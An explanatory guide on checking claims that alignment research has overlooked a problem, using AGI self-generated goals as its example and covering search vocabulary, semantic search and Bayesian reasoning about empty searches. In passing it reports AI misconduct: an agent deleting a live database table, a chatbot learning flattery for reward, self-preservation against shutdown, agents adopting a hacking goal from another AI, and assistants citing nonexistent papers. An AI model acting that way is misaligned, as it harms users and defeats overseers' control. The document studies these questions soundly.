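# How to check a claim that AI alignment research has overlooked a problem

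## What a blind-spot claim says and what would refute it

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems, including future ones far more capable than today's, pursue the goals people intend. It overlaps with AI safety, a wider label that also covers misuse, security and policy. People inside and outside the field often make blind-spot claims, which are claims that alignment research as a whole, not just one group in it, has missed an important problem. Such a claim may well be true, since fields do miss things, but often nobody could check it because it doesn't specify exactly what the problem is, who should have noticed it, or what would count as noticing.

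The running example here is the claim that alignment research has overlooked the possibility that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) will generate its own goals. An AGI is an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. The claim is worded too loosely to make it easy to decide whether a given paper is about that possibility or about something else.

### Who belongs to the field

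The word "alignment" has several meanings, and each has its own researchers. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three aims: getting systems to do the tasks users set them, keeping systems from worsening social ills such as bias or addiction, and keeping future systems from taking over. Self-generated goals matter mostly to people concerned about takeover. Someone who trains an image model to write accurate captions also does "alignment" in the task sense, but has no professional reason to consider what goals an AGI might have.

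The people who do worry about advanced AI are spread across very different kinds of organisation. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post that counts staff at each organisation, estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work in technical safety research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The technical list includes company teams (40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind), university groups (15 around David Krueger at Cambridge), nonprofits (31 at METR, which measures what AI models can do) and a government body (50 at the UK's AI Security Institute).

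These numbers from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* are rough guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output. One commenter noticed that revisions had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the current count might be too low by 50 to 100 percent. Comments on another copy of the post gave reasons both to lower the count and to raise it. An employee of one Cambridge centre thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there belonged in a count focused on advanced AI, while someone else pointed to a huge social-science literature on AI governance. A count by organisation also mostly misses people who write about alignment on public forums such as LessWrong without holding a job in the field, and many alignment arguments appear there first.

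Whether a blind-spot claim holds up can depend on who counts as part of the field. Defining the field more broadly makes it easier to refute a claim that nobody has described a problem, because more people could have described it. But if the claim is that too small a share of the field works on the problem, a broader definition makes it easier to support, because most of the added people work on other things.

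### Absence, shortage and framing

"Overlooked" can mean at least three things, and the evidence that settles one of them may be beside the point for another.

An absence claim is the claim that nobody in the field has described the problem. In the running example, it is that no alignment researcher has ever described an AGI arriving at goals of its own. A single earlier work that describes this refutes the claim, even if the work is obscure and people did little or nothing about the problem afterwards. Papers on neighbouring problems, such as making chatbots follow instructions, do not refute it, however many there are.

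Someone who makes a shortage claim concedes that the problem is known but says that it gets less work than its importance warrants. For example, they might say that researchers know an AGI might generate its own goals, but that too few of them work on it. One good earlier paper would refute an absence claim, but it hardly weakens a shortage claim, and may even support it if the paper came out ten years ago and nobody followed it up. A count would refute a shortage claim if it showed at least as much work as the claimant had said would be enough. If the claimant never named an amount, no count can refute the claim, since researchers could always do more. The claim also depends on a judgement of importance that no count can settle, so two people can agree that six researchers work on a problem and still disagree about whether that is too few.

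A framing claim is subtler. The claimant accepts that the field works on something similar, but argues that its terms leave out the mechanism that matters. For example, the claimant might say that researchers study AI systems with wrong goals, but treat a wrong goal as something a designer specified badly or training instilled, and so leave out the step where the system works out for itself what to pursue. Refuting this requires work that uses the supposedly missing step, under whatever name, as part of its explanation. Other papers on wrong goals aren't enough, because the claimant has already granted that they exist. If the claim is about how the field usually talks, the refuting work must also be among the texts the field relies on, not an outlier.

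Real claims tend to blur these together. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* says that governance has "largely overlooked" large-scale suffering caused by AI and asks for "much greater attention" to it. A single earlier paper would not refute this, even though the word "overlooked" may suggest it would, because "largely" and "greater" allow for some existing work.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the framing claim that even people who write at length about humanity losing control to AI do not first establish what control is. If that means everyone, a single earlier definition would refute it. The paper itself discusses work that comes fairly close to providing one, a 2022 paper by Nyholm that analyses control as direct or indirect, robust or unrobust. Elsewhere it says only that existing work "often" lacks a definition. That claim is easier to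 defend, and checking it requires counting how many works define control and how many do not.

### Which goals count as self-generated

Self-generated goals are goals that an AI system's designers did not give it and that it arrives at itself, for example by reasoning about what it wants. This definition conveys the right idea but is too loose for sorting papers. People use "its own goals" for very different things, so two readers relying on the phrase alone would classify the same papers differently. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate a list of risks, one of which was AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. Some respondents objected that AI has no goals of its own. Another described a coding agent that deletes a table from a live database while working through a checklist it wrote for itself,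 and said, "That's still an AI goal." *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, states that AI agents "already promote goals of their own". Its examples of unintended goals include a chatbot that learned to flatter its users because flattery earned rewards.

Three conditions remove most of the disagreement. A work describes self-generated goals if the system in it has a goal that

- the system pursues for its own sake, so that it would carry on even if its users cancelled the task it was working on;
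- nobody handed to it, whether a designer, a user or another AI system;
- the system reached while running, by reasoning about what it wants or by some comparable process, and did not simply carry over from training.

The work has to give enough detail for a reader to check all of these. It does not have to use the phrase "self-generated goals", but a passing remark that AI might "develop its own goals" does not qualify, because it does not explain how that would happen.

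A subgoal that a system chooses in order to serve a given task does not count. The coding agent picked its own subtask, and no human wanted the result, but if the user cancels the job, the agent has no reason left to touch the table. The same applies to some of the best-known ideas in the field. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) recounts that Omohundro described self-protection as a "drive" of goal-directed systems in 2008, and that Bostrom described self-preservation in 2012 as a convergent instrumental value, roughly something that helps with almost any final goal. On this account, a system protects itself because it cannot finish its work if someone switches it off. Such self-protection could be very dangerous, but it still serves the original goal.

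A goal mislearned in training is harder to judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads it to pursue something unintended in new situations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which an agent trained on a game with keys and chests came to collect keys for their own sake and neglected the chests.

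Neither agent's goal served a further goal, and no designer gave it to the agent. Both agents fail only the last condition, because they acquired their goals through training and not through their own reasoning. Some readers will find this exclusion harsh, but a looser definition, covering any goal the designers did not intend, would include the whole literature on goal misgeneralization and make the absence claim easy to refute. Whoever makes the claim presumably knows about the coin example and means something else, so the stricter definition gives the claim its best chance.

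*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also contains an argument that no existing example comes close to the degree of misgeneralization a catastrophe would require, and that many examples depend on very simple systems. Such an argument is relevant to how important a problem is, and therefore to a shortage claim, but not to whether anyone has described the problem.

A goal adopted after reflection does count, and is the central case. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), a forum post about AGI built from large language models (the kind of system behind today's chatbots), describes an imagined agent that is assembling product reviews. The agent splits the job into subgoals, such as sorting real reviews from fake ones, and after finishing each one it asks itself why it was doing that. Its answers lead back to the user's request. Then it asks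 why it follows users' requests at all. The subgoal of sorting reviews does not count, but whatever the agent concludes from this last question might, because it may be a goal nobody gave it.

The word "might" is there because reflection can end in several places. If the agent concludes that its goal is to be helpful, harmless and honest in the way its creators intended, it has returned to the goal it was meant to have. If it concludes that harmlessness outranks everything and requires forcing humans to be safe, it has reinterpreted a value the designers gave it. A workable rule is to count a reinterpretation when it calls for actions the designers meant the original goal to exclude. This danger counts because reasoning while running changed what the agent pursues. That holds even though the post also presents it as misgeneralization that reasoning reveals, which might lead a reader to group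 it with the coin example.

An incident from July 2026 provides another test case. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they got this goal from another AI agent, not a human. Because the goal was given to them, their case fails the test. For the agent that supplied the goal, the answer depends on whether it wanted the hack for its own sake or as a step in some task.

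### Fixing the claim before the search

Once the problem is defined, a claim must also specify a period, a population and an amount of work before anyone can test it. This template covers all four: *in this period, this population produced less than this amount of work on this problem*. The three forms of the running example could be written as follows.

| | Absence claim | Shortage claim | Framing claim |
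|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | An AGI with self-generated goals, as defined above | The same | The step in which a system reasons its way to a new goal |
| Population | Anyone writing on alignment, forum posts included | Technical safety researchers | The surveys and textbooks newcomers read |
| Period | Any time before the claim | The year before the claim | The three years before the claim |
| Enough | One work | Six full-time researchers | Half of those texts discuss the step |

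The entries are examples, and a claimant may have good reasons to choose others. Six researchers is one percent of the 600 in the head count. If the true count is 50 to 100 percent higher, one percent is nine to twelve people, so it is better to specify either a number of people or a share. The period also needs some thought, because a search that begins in 2016 would miss Omohundro and Bostrom. Jha and colleagues date the phrase "AI alignment" to around that year, but they trace the worry about takeover to Alan Turing in 1951.

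Some claimants already do most of this. The forum post about reasoning agents reports that, as of September 2025, its author had found no empirical work that directly investigates what happens when models reason about their goals. It names the nearest precedent, a 2024 study by Lucassen and colleagues of whether models move sensibly from subgoals back up to parent goals, and asks readers for anything missed. One earlier experiment on that question would refute the claim. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* puts the chance that others have already considered its question exhaustively at 70 percent or more, and asks for links.

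The template matters most when someone finds a paper that refutes the claim. Suppose a claimant says that nobody has considered AGI generating its own goals, and a critic cites the coin experiment. The claimant replies that this was a training error and that the claim was about reflection. The critic then cites the post about the reflecting agent, and the claimant objects that it is a forum post and that serious research means refereed papers. When the critic finds a refereed paper, the claimant says that it treats the matter as a side issue, or that it concerns language models and the claim was about some other kind of AGI.

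Any one of these replies could be fair, but together they make the claim impossible to refute. Each one shrinks the set of works that could refute it, and if a problem is described in enough detail, nobody will have written about exactly that problem. Someone claiming a shortage of work can do the same by raising the amount that counts as enough.

If both sides fill in the template before anyone searches, they will already know whether the coin experiment counts as a refutation. The claimant can still make a narrower claim afterwards, but that is a new claim and needs its own argument for why it matters. The case for worrying about AGI with its own goals does not automatically apply to AGI of one particular design whose goals no refereed paper has treated as its main topic. Filling in the template first also makes it harder for critics to stretch the definition until the deleted database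 table counts as a refutation.

Another way to protect a claim is to treat disagreement as further evidence for it. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment*, which argues that most of the field works on easy problems, comes close to this when it predicts that researchers who flinch from the hard ones will always find a rationalization, though it does link to his arguments on the substance. Tomoko Mitsuoka's *Why AI Safety's Measurement Frameworks Are Blind to the Risks Already Happening* (2026) does it outright. The organisers of an AI safety hackathon had told Mitsuoka that her evidence of manipulation by chatbots was qualitative and did not fit their models, and she presented their answer as an instance of the pattern she had documented. A commenter objected that this was a "fully general defense", available to anyone whether or not they were right. Mitsuoka agreed and said she would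 remove the argument.

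## Searching for the problem under other names

Once both sides have agreed what the claim covers, the next step is to search the literature. The obvious search for the running example is "self-generated goals" together with "AGI". If it turns up little, the claim may still be wrong, because the search would miss any papers that describe the same problem in other terms.

People who claim that a problem has been overlooked are badly placed to guess what others have called it. Bates (1996), in *Human, Database, and Domain Factors in Content Indexing and Access*, points out that a librarian indexing a document has it in front of them, whereas a person searching has to describe something they do not yet know. This is harder still for someone who thinks that nobody has described the problem, because they have had to name it themselves and have no reason to expect that anyone else chose the same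 name.

### How rarely two people pick the same word

In the classic study, *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (1987), Furnas, Landauer and colleagues examined the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas where computer users have to enter the right word. In every area, the chance that two people favoured the same term was below 20 percent. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, gives the study's range as 7 to 18 percent and lists words people might try when they want to remove a file, including delete, erase, kill, omit, destroy and trash. Dumais, one of the four people who ran the study, restates the same result in rounder numbers in *Information Retrieval*, as 10 to 20 percent depending on the task.

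Adding more words helps, up to a point. *Topic Maps and the "Vocabulary Problem"* (Durusau, 2010) quotes an introduction in which Furnas and colleagues reported that long lists of alternative words could raise success rates threefold to fivefold. According to Brennan, even 20 synonyms for a single command brought the match rate only to about 80 percent.

These experiments were about everyday objects and computer commands. Research papers can be easier to search for, because an abstract contains a couple of hundred words that might match a query, and researchers in one field tend to settle on standard terms. Searching across fields is harder. Brennan and a colleague found that people in separate conversations about the same common object chose the same term only 10 percent of the time, although two people who kept talking to each other soon agreed on one. If research communities work like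 conversations, a searcher who lacks one community's term will miss most of what that community has written.

Dumais reports that in controlled tests of document searches, people routinely missed 50 to 80 percent of the relevant material the testers knew was there. Practice does not solve this problem. Bates cites a 1988 study by Saracevic and Kantor in which pairs of experienced searchers worked on identical questions, and in 800 comparisons only 1.5 percent of their search formulations were the same.

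Bates also tried this herself on the web in 1996. She worded a question about free speech on the internet in four ways, such as "freedom of speech" with "Internet" and "First Amendment" with "Web", and compared the first ten results for each. The four lists had no address in common. She then paired each of four expressions for free speech with each of four for the internet, and the 16 searches returned 138 different entries among their 160 top-ten results. Search engines have improved since then, and works missing from one top ten may have appeared further down that list, but few people checking a blind-spot claim will read that far.

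People rarely notice any of this because a poor query still returns plenty of results. Bates suggests that someone with 300 hits can't tell that the database holds 10,500 records on the topic. The problem is worse in writing about AI risk, where the vocabulary is so unsettled that different words describe identical concerns, as Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) remark in *The AI risk repository*.

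### When two literatures share no words at all

Sometimes the parts of an idea are spread across separate literatures and no single work contains them all. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued without any new medical data that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers narrow in the cold. *EpiphaNet* recounts that he searched the literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells. He then searched the literature on those blood factors for articles whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.

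*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes the general method. The searcher lists the terms that appear in the titles of papers on both topic A and topic C, and uses these shared terms, B, to connect the two topics. In this case, A was fish oil, C was Raynaud's and B was blood viscosity. A search for "fish oil" and "Raynaud's" would have found nothing, because researchers on the two topics did not cite each other and had no reason to use each other's words.

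In his letter *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson wrote that nobody before him had proposed the link between fish oil and Raynaud's, and cited a clinical trial in support of it. The full report of the trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), is more qualified than his letter. Among 32 patients, those who took fish oil went longer in the cold before an attack. Their median time rose from about 31 minutes to 46 after six weeks. The benefit appeared in people with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, but not in those whose Raynaud's accompanies another disease. The trial was small, but it suggests that Swanson had found a real link by reading.

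On Swanson's account, a claim in 1985 that nobody had proposed fish oil for Raynaud's would have been true, although all the evidence was already in print. Similarly, suppose roboticists have described machines that make up their own goals, and alignment researchers have described the harm that wrong goals could do. Together these imply something close to the running example, but refuting the claim that nobody has raised it requires finding a work that combines the two. Searching with words from both fields may turn up such a work, since anyone who had combined the two ideas would probably use both vocabularies.

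### The search step by step

The first step is to break the problem into parts, because authors who use different names for the whole problem may still use the same name for a part. Most problems about AI can be divided into a system, a process and an outcome. The next step is to list other terms for each part, including older terms and terms from other disciplines.

| Part | Claimant's words | Other words to try |
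|---|---|---|
| System | AGI | superintelligence, autonomous agent, language-model agent, cognitive architecture; from the 1960s, "ultraintelligent machine" |
| Process | reasoning about what it wants | reflection, introspection, self-modification, goal formulation; from philosophy, "deliberation about ends" |
| Outcome | goals its designers did not give it | own goals, new goals, terminal goals, final ends, value change, preference change |

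It helps to ask what someone in another field would call the problem. For example, a philosopher of action might well ask whether an agent can deliberate about its ends or only about the means to them, but would not describe it as "generating a goal". Professional searchers have long kept lists of alternative terms for topics that come up often. Bates says that they call a stored list a "hedge" and compile it from several thesauri, taking every relevant term whether or not the database officially uses it.

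The third step is to combine the lists. Most scholarly databases accept OR between words for the same part and AND between parts:

```
(AGI OR superintelligence OR "autonomous agent" OR "ultraintelligent machine")
AND (reflection OR introspection OR deliberation OR "goal formulation")
AND ("own goals" OR "new goals" OR "terminal goals" OR "value change")
```

This single query covers 64 combinations. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a literature review, used the same approach on a larger scale. Its first layer held terms for AI and machine learning, its second held "safe", "robust" and "align" with any ending, and its third held words for the stages of a system's life, such as "design", "deploy" and "delete". The search found 2,666 distinct papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added another 117. After screening and reading, 383 remained.

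Each AND also makes a query miss more relevant works, though. Suppose each of the three lists catches 80 percent of the relevant works, about the rate Brennan gives for 20 synonyms. If the gaps in the lists are independent, a query that requires all three parts finds 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. Running three queries with two parts each (system and process, system and outcome, process and outcome) finds every work that at least two of the lists catch, or about 90 percent. In practice the gaps won't be independent, because an author who uses an unusual word for the process probably uses unusual words for the rest, so the gain will be smaller. The two-part queries also return far more irrelevant material, but the extra reading is usually worth it for an absence claim, because a single work can refute one.

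Fourth, the searcher reads the first search results for their vocabulary as much as for their content. Author keywords, the related-work section and the titles in the reference list are the quickest places to find new terms. A paper about something else can still be useful if it mentions what another group calls the problem.

The searcher adds the new terms to the lists and repeats the search until new terms stop bringing in new works that meet the definition or come close to it. Other new works don't count, since almost any added word will bring in something. It is also easy to stop too early, because terms taken from alignment papers lead to more alignment papers. After a few rounds, the searcher may have exhausted one community's vocabulary without trying another's. Starting again from a different discipline is a better check than another round in the same one.

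The searcher logs every query, including those that find nothing. Each entry needs the exact wording, where and when the query was run, how many results it returned, how many of those somebody looked at, and which works and terms came out of it. Because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh published their search terms and the date they finalised the search, 1 November 2023, readers can see that their review could not have found a database entry from 2024 and that their search terms included no word for goals, values or preferences. That omission was reasonable for their question, which was about types of risk and ways to reduce them. But their database search would have missed a paper on how agents revise their goals unless its title, abstract or keywords also contained a word such as "safe" or "robust".

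### Terms for the running example

The table below lists some initial search terms for self-generated goals. The last column compares each term's usual meaning with the definition's three conditions, which are that the system pursues the goal for its own sake, was not given the goal, and arrived at it while running.

| Term | Field of origin | Fit with the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralization | Machine learning and alignment | Near miss: the goal comes from training |
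| Mesa-optimization (training produces a system that itself optimizes for some objective) | Alignment | Near miss: this objective also comes from training |
| Instrumental convergence | Philosophy and early AI safety | Poor: the goals serve some other goal |
| Goal drift | Research on language-model agents | Partial: the change happens while the system runs, but often without any reasoning about goals |
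| Value drift | Writing on how people's values change; later alignment | Partial: covers a change of values from any cause |
| Emergent value systems | Research on language models | Near miss: preferences found in trained models, usually with no account of reflection |
| Reflective stability | Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents | Close: concerns whether an agent that examines its goals would keep them |
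| Intrinsic motivation | Psychology; later robotics and reinforcement learning | Partial: the system picks its own targets, but designers supply the drive, such as curiosity |
| Autotelic agents (agents that set their own goals) | Developmental robotics | Close in process, but the goals usually serve a built-in drive to learn |
| Goal reasoning | AI planning | Close in process, but new goals usually serve a mission that people assigned |
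| Goal autonomy | Research on multi-agent systems in the 1990s | Close: the agent has goals it did not adopt from others, though built-in motives may be their source |

None of these terms is a synonym for self-generated goals, and searching for only one would give a lopsided picture. The terms that alignment researchers coined mostly describe goals that are bad for people but come out of training. Researchers in robotics and planning write about systems that form goals as they run, but seldom as a danger. Reflective stability comes closest to covering both the danger and the forming of new goals, but the term refers to the good outcome, in which an agent's goals survive its own scrutiny. The running example would therefore appear in that literature as a failure of reflective stability, and someone searching for "new goals" might never find it.

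The entries give each term's usual meaning, but a particular work may fit the problem better or worse than its label suggests. A paper on goal drift, for example, might include an agent that persuades itself to adopt a new goal. The table supplies search terms and a rough idea of what they will find, but each result still needs to be read.

### Where to look

Alignment research has no single index. On arXiv, the free repository where most machine-learning papers first appear, the search covers titles, abstracts and other descriptive fields but not the full text, so it will miss a paper that discusses self-generated goals only in its fifth section. Google Scholar searches the full text of many papers and is better for unusual phrases, but it handles long combined queries poorly. Scopus and Web of Science, the two databases that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used, handle long queries well and also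 cover philosophy and psychology. However, they leave material out, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that relying on peer-reviewed work means missing much of the field, including papers that exist only as preprints and the discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum.

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are essential for checking a claim about alignment, because some of the field's arguments were never published anywhere else. Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, so one search can cover both. It is worth searching comments separately, because a commenter may have described the problem in three paragraphs under a post about something else. The template determines whether such a comment counts as a work. For the running example's absence claim, it includes forum posts and would presumably include a comment with enough detail to check.

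System cards are easy to forget. AI companies publish these documents with a new model to describe how they tested it and how it behaved. They can run to hundreds of pages, and scholarly indexes often don't list them, so the reliable method is to download each one and search the text. A passage on a model's apparent goals might be under a heading about alignment, or just as easily under one about model welfare, which concerns whether the model's own interests matter.

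Older AI research and philosophy need a different approach, because a paper from 1995, for example, would not use the phrase "AI alignment". Most of the useful search terms for this work come from the process and outcome lists, combined with "agent", "robot" or "machine" for the system. Specialist indexes such as PhilPapers, which covers philosophy, are more useful than a general search engine that favours recent pages.

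### What semantic search and AI assistants miss

Semantic search tries to get around the vocabulary problem by comparing meanings, or at least patterns of word use, rather than the words themselves. *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues, 1990) describes an early version. The method started with a large table of which terms occurred in which documents, and reduced it mathematically to about 100 dimensions, so that documents with similar patterns of words ended up near one another. A query became a point in the same space, and the system returned the documents closest to it. If "access" and "retrieval" nearly always occur together in a collection, a search for one can find a document that contains only the other.

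Dumais gives a small example with nine titles, five on how people interact with computers and four on graph theory, a branch of mathematics. An ordinary search for "human computer interaction" found three of the five and missed two that were worded in terms of users and systems. The semantic method found all five and none of the mathematics. On a larger test of 1,033 medical abstracts and 30 queries, it did 30 percent better than matching words, but it still missed many relevant abstracts. Current systems use neural networks trained on far more text and should do better, although we can't tell from these old figures by how much.

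Semantic search has two limits for checking a blind-spot claim. It infers which words are related from the contexts they appear in, so it has little evidence for connecting the terms of two communities that share little vocabulary, which is when a searcher most needs help. It also returns the nearest documents however distant they are, so a search for a problem that nobody has described still produces a full page of plausible results, and the searcher must decide where the relevant ones end. Semantic search works best alongside word searches, with a few full sentences that describe the problem in different ways as queries.

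Language-model research assistants turn a question into searches, read some of the results and write an answer. They can make mistakes at each step. An assistant may choose its search words as narrowly as a person would, stop after the first few pages of results, or misjudge a paper from its abstract. It may also cite a paper that doesn't exist, or credit a real one with an argument it doesn't contain.

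The *Methodology* page of the 2025 Shallow Review, a yearly list of technical work on AGI safety, describes such a search. The team gathered more than 3,000 links, partly by searching abstracts for words such as "steerability", a term some academics use for alignment. They then had a language model discard irrelevant links and sort the rest by topic. After finding "systematic omissions", they went through the material by hand. This manual pass covered only links the model had kept, so it could correct wrong labels but could not by itself recover discarded papers. However, they had set the filter to discard cautiously, and they added many more links themselves.

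This is one team's experience with the models of 2025. The reviewers did not publish an omission rate, and they knew of no proper study of "LLM laziness", the tendency of language models to do only part of a long job. Newer models may miss less, but whether they miss papers at random or systematically matters as much as how many they miss. A second run will probably catch some of the papers dropped at random, but a filter with systematic gaps may drop the same unusual papers each time. Work that describes a familiar problem in unfamiliar terms is a likely candidate for being dropped repeatedly.

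These omissions occurred even though the reviewers gave the model one simple task at a time and watched the results closely, so a searcher should not let a model decide which works are relevant. An assistant is probably most useful for the second step of the procedure, suggesting what planners, psychologists or philosophers call a thing, because a bad suggestion there wastes only one query. It can also propose candidate works, if the searcher opens each one and finds the passage. If it answers that nobody has written about the problem, the searcher should ask which queries it ran and where, log them with the model's name and the date, and give the answer no more weight than those queries justify. "Find the earliest description of an AI system that reasons its way to a new goal" is a better prompt than "Has the field overlooked this?", which encourages the model to agree.

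### When the same word names a different problem

Widening a search brings in works that share only a word with the problem. Furnas and colleagues measured this error as well. According to Brennan, in an application with only 25 commands, two people who chose the same term meant the same command only 15 percent of the time. Deerwester and colleagues illustrate both errors with an invented query about looking up information by computer. The search misses a relevant document that shares no word with the query, and returns an irrelevant one because it contains "information" and "computer".

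When the Shallow Review's team searched for "alignment", they had to remove papers on sequence indexing, where the word means something else. Irrelevant papers are harder to spot when they are also about AI. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for "safe", "robust" and "align" and kept 383 papers. The largest group was about noise and outliers, for instance how to stop a classifier from failing on corrupted images. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, which included work on agents that can modify their own code. A critic who cited all 383 papers to show that researchers have covered the running example would mostly be citing work on other problems.

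Some search results for self-generated goals are easy to dismiss, such as those about football for "own goals" or about schoolchildren and office workers for "intrinsic motivation". A paper about a robot that "generates its own goals" is harder to judge. Suppose the robot invents the task of stacking blocks, practises until it has mastered it, and moves on to another. Nobody told it to stack blocks, and it came up with the idea while running, so it meets two of the conditions. But it stacks blocks because its designers built it to seek out things it can learn, and it drops the blocks once they have nothing more to teach it, so its goal serves another that the designers supplied. The robot is also nowhere near an AGI, which the absence claim specifies.

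Recording why each near miss was ruled out, next to the query that found it, lets a critic dispute the judgement without repeating the search. A note such as "Goal serves a built-in drive; not an AGI" takes a few seconds to write.

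## What an empty search shows

If a searcher follows the whole procedure and finds no work that meets the definition, that is some evidence that no such work exists, provided the search had some chance of finding it. The evidence is stronger if that chance was high. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) warned medical researchers against treating a clinical trial that found no statistically significant effect as proof that there is no effect. A similar caution applies to an empty search, although the paper's title is too strong if taken literally.

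### Bayes' rule for a failed search

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Applying it here requires the probability, before the search, that a relevant work exists and the probability that the search would find the work if it existed. For a typical work, the second probability is the search's recall, the share of all relevant works that it finds.

Say that the odds are even and that the search would find a relevant work 80 percent of the time. Now imagine 100 disputes like this one. In 50 of them a work exists, and the search finds it in 40 and misses it in 10. In the other 50 nothing exists, so the search always comes back empty. That makes 60 empty searches, 10 of which missed something, so after an empty search there is still about a 17 percent chance that the work exists. With *p* for the starting probability and *r* for recall, the formula is:

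```
P(exists, given nothing found) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]
```

The table gives the result for other values.

| Recall | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% | 82% |
| 80% | 5% | 17% | 64% |
| 95% | 1% | 5% | 31% |

The starting probability is partly a matter of judgement. For the running example's absence claim, even odds that a refuting work exists are probably too low, because the claim covers anyone who has ever written on alignment, and one detailed forum comment would refute it. But people who start with different odds can still agree on how much an empty search should change them. An empty search with 80 percent recall divides the odds that a work exists by five, so odds of one to one become one to five (17 percent), and nine to one becomes nine to five (64 percent).

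In the top row, the search hardly changes anything. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that this probabilistic view does not fit the sciences of the distant past, where researchers draw on missing evidence even though they seldom had much reason to expect any. According to Brewer, they do this because treating the gap as meaningful gives them a way to investigate related assumptions. An empty search can likewise prompt someone checking a blind-spot claim to ask whether authors would have used the words in the query, but a search with 20 percent recall is still weak evidence that nothing exists.

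### When one fault hides every work

So far the calculation assumes that at most one relevant work exists. If there are three, and the search has an independent 80 percent chance of finding each, it misses all of them 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of the time. If three works and none were equally likely before the search, an empty result leaves less than a 1 percent chance that the three exist. An empty search therefore rules out a whole literature much more reliably than it rules out one obscure post.

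Independence is a lot to assume, though, as the search for a lost aircraft shows. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, two ships listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on its two flight recorders but heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) estimated the chance that the ships would have detected at least one beacon in the waters they covered. They gave each beacon an 80 percent chance of surviving the crash and the ships a 90 percent chance of hearing one that worked. If the beacons survived or broke independently, the chance of detecting at least one was 92 percent. If the crash would have spared both or destroyed both, it was 72 percent. They thought the second case more likely and gave it three times the weight of the first, which produced an overall estimate of 77 percent.

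In April 2011 a new search found the wreck within a week, in an area where the ships had listened for its beacons. Investigators recovered one beacon, which produced no signal even when they attached a charged battery. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, says that his team should have calculated a joint probability for where the wreck lay and whether the beacons worked.

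The same can be done for a literature search. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the searcher has the wrong vocabulary and would find nothing even if relevant work exists, and an 80 percent chance that the vocabulary is right and would find everything. Average recall is still 80 percent, but now the number of relevant works makes no difference. If the odds that such work exists were even before the search, an empty result leaves a 17 percent chance that it does. An empty result also raises the chance that the vocabulary is wrong from 20 percent to 33 percent, so the searcher should become more suspicious of the search as well as more confident in the claim.

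In practice, the misses of different searches are partly independent and partly due to shared causes. Ewald and colleagues (2022) looked at 265 references that the searches had missed even though they were in the databases. Of these, 30 percent had no abstract and 28 percent dated from before 1991, compared with 11 percent and 17 percent of the references the searches found. Forum posts rarely have abstracts, and many older philosophy papers lack them too, so a search that misses one of them may well miss others for the same reason.

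### Testing the search on known works

All of these calculations require a figure for recall, and the 80 percent used so far is a guess. During the search for Flight 447, a ship towing sonar detected objects as small as oil drums on the seabed, which showed that the sonar worked. A searcher can similarly test a query by checking whether it finds works already known to be relevant.

Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*, describe how to test how well a query finds relevant works. Before writing any queries, the searcher collects a benchmark set of relevant works from sources such as earlier reviews and experts' recommendations, not from the databases to be searched. For each database, the searcher then removes the works that the database does not hold, runs the query, and counts how many of the remaining works it returns.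 If the query returns 16 of 20, its relative recall is 80 percent. This is only an estimate of true recall, which nobody can calculate without knowing every relevant work.

Few people do this, even in fields with strict rules for searching. Lagisz and colleagues checked 100 systematic reviews from many disciplines and 100 protocols from Cochrane, which is known for rigorous reviews of medical evidence. One review and one protocol included such a test.

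Excluding benchmark works that a database lacks makes sense for judging a query, but it overstates how much the search as a whole has found. If a database holds 15 of 20 benchmark works and the query finds 12 of them, the query's recall is 80 percent, but the search has found only 60 percent of the set. The lower figure is the relevant one for a claim that research has overlooked a problem.

Small benchmark sets also give only rough estimates of recall. Monash University Library's *Review and test your search* advises that ten works are enough to show that a search is on the right track and 25 give more confidence. If a query finds 8 of 10, a standard 95 percent interval for its recall runs from about 49 to 94 percent. Finding 20 of 25 narrows that to between 61 and 91 percent. If the odds that a relevant work exists were even before the search, and the 8-of-10 query then finds nothing, the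 chance that it missed one could be from 5 to 34 percent.

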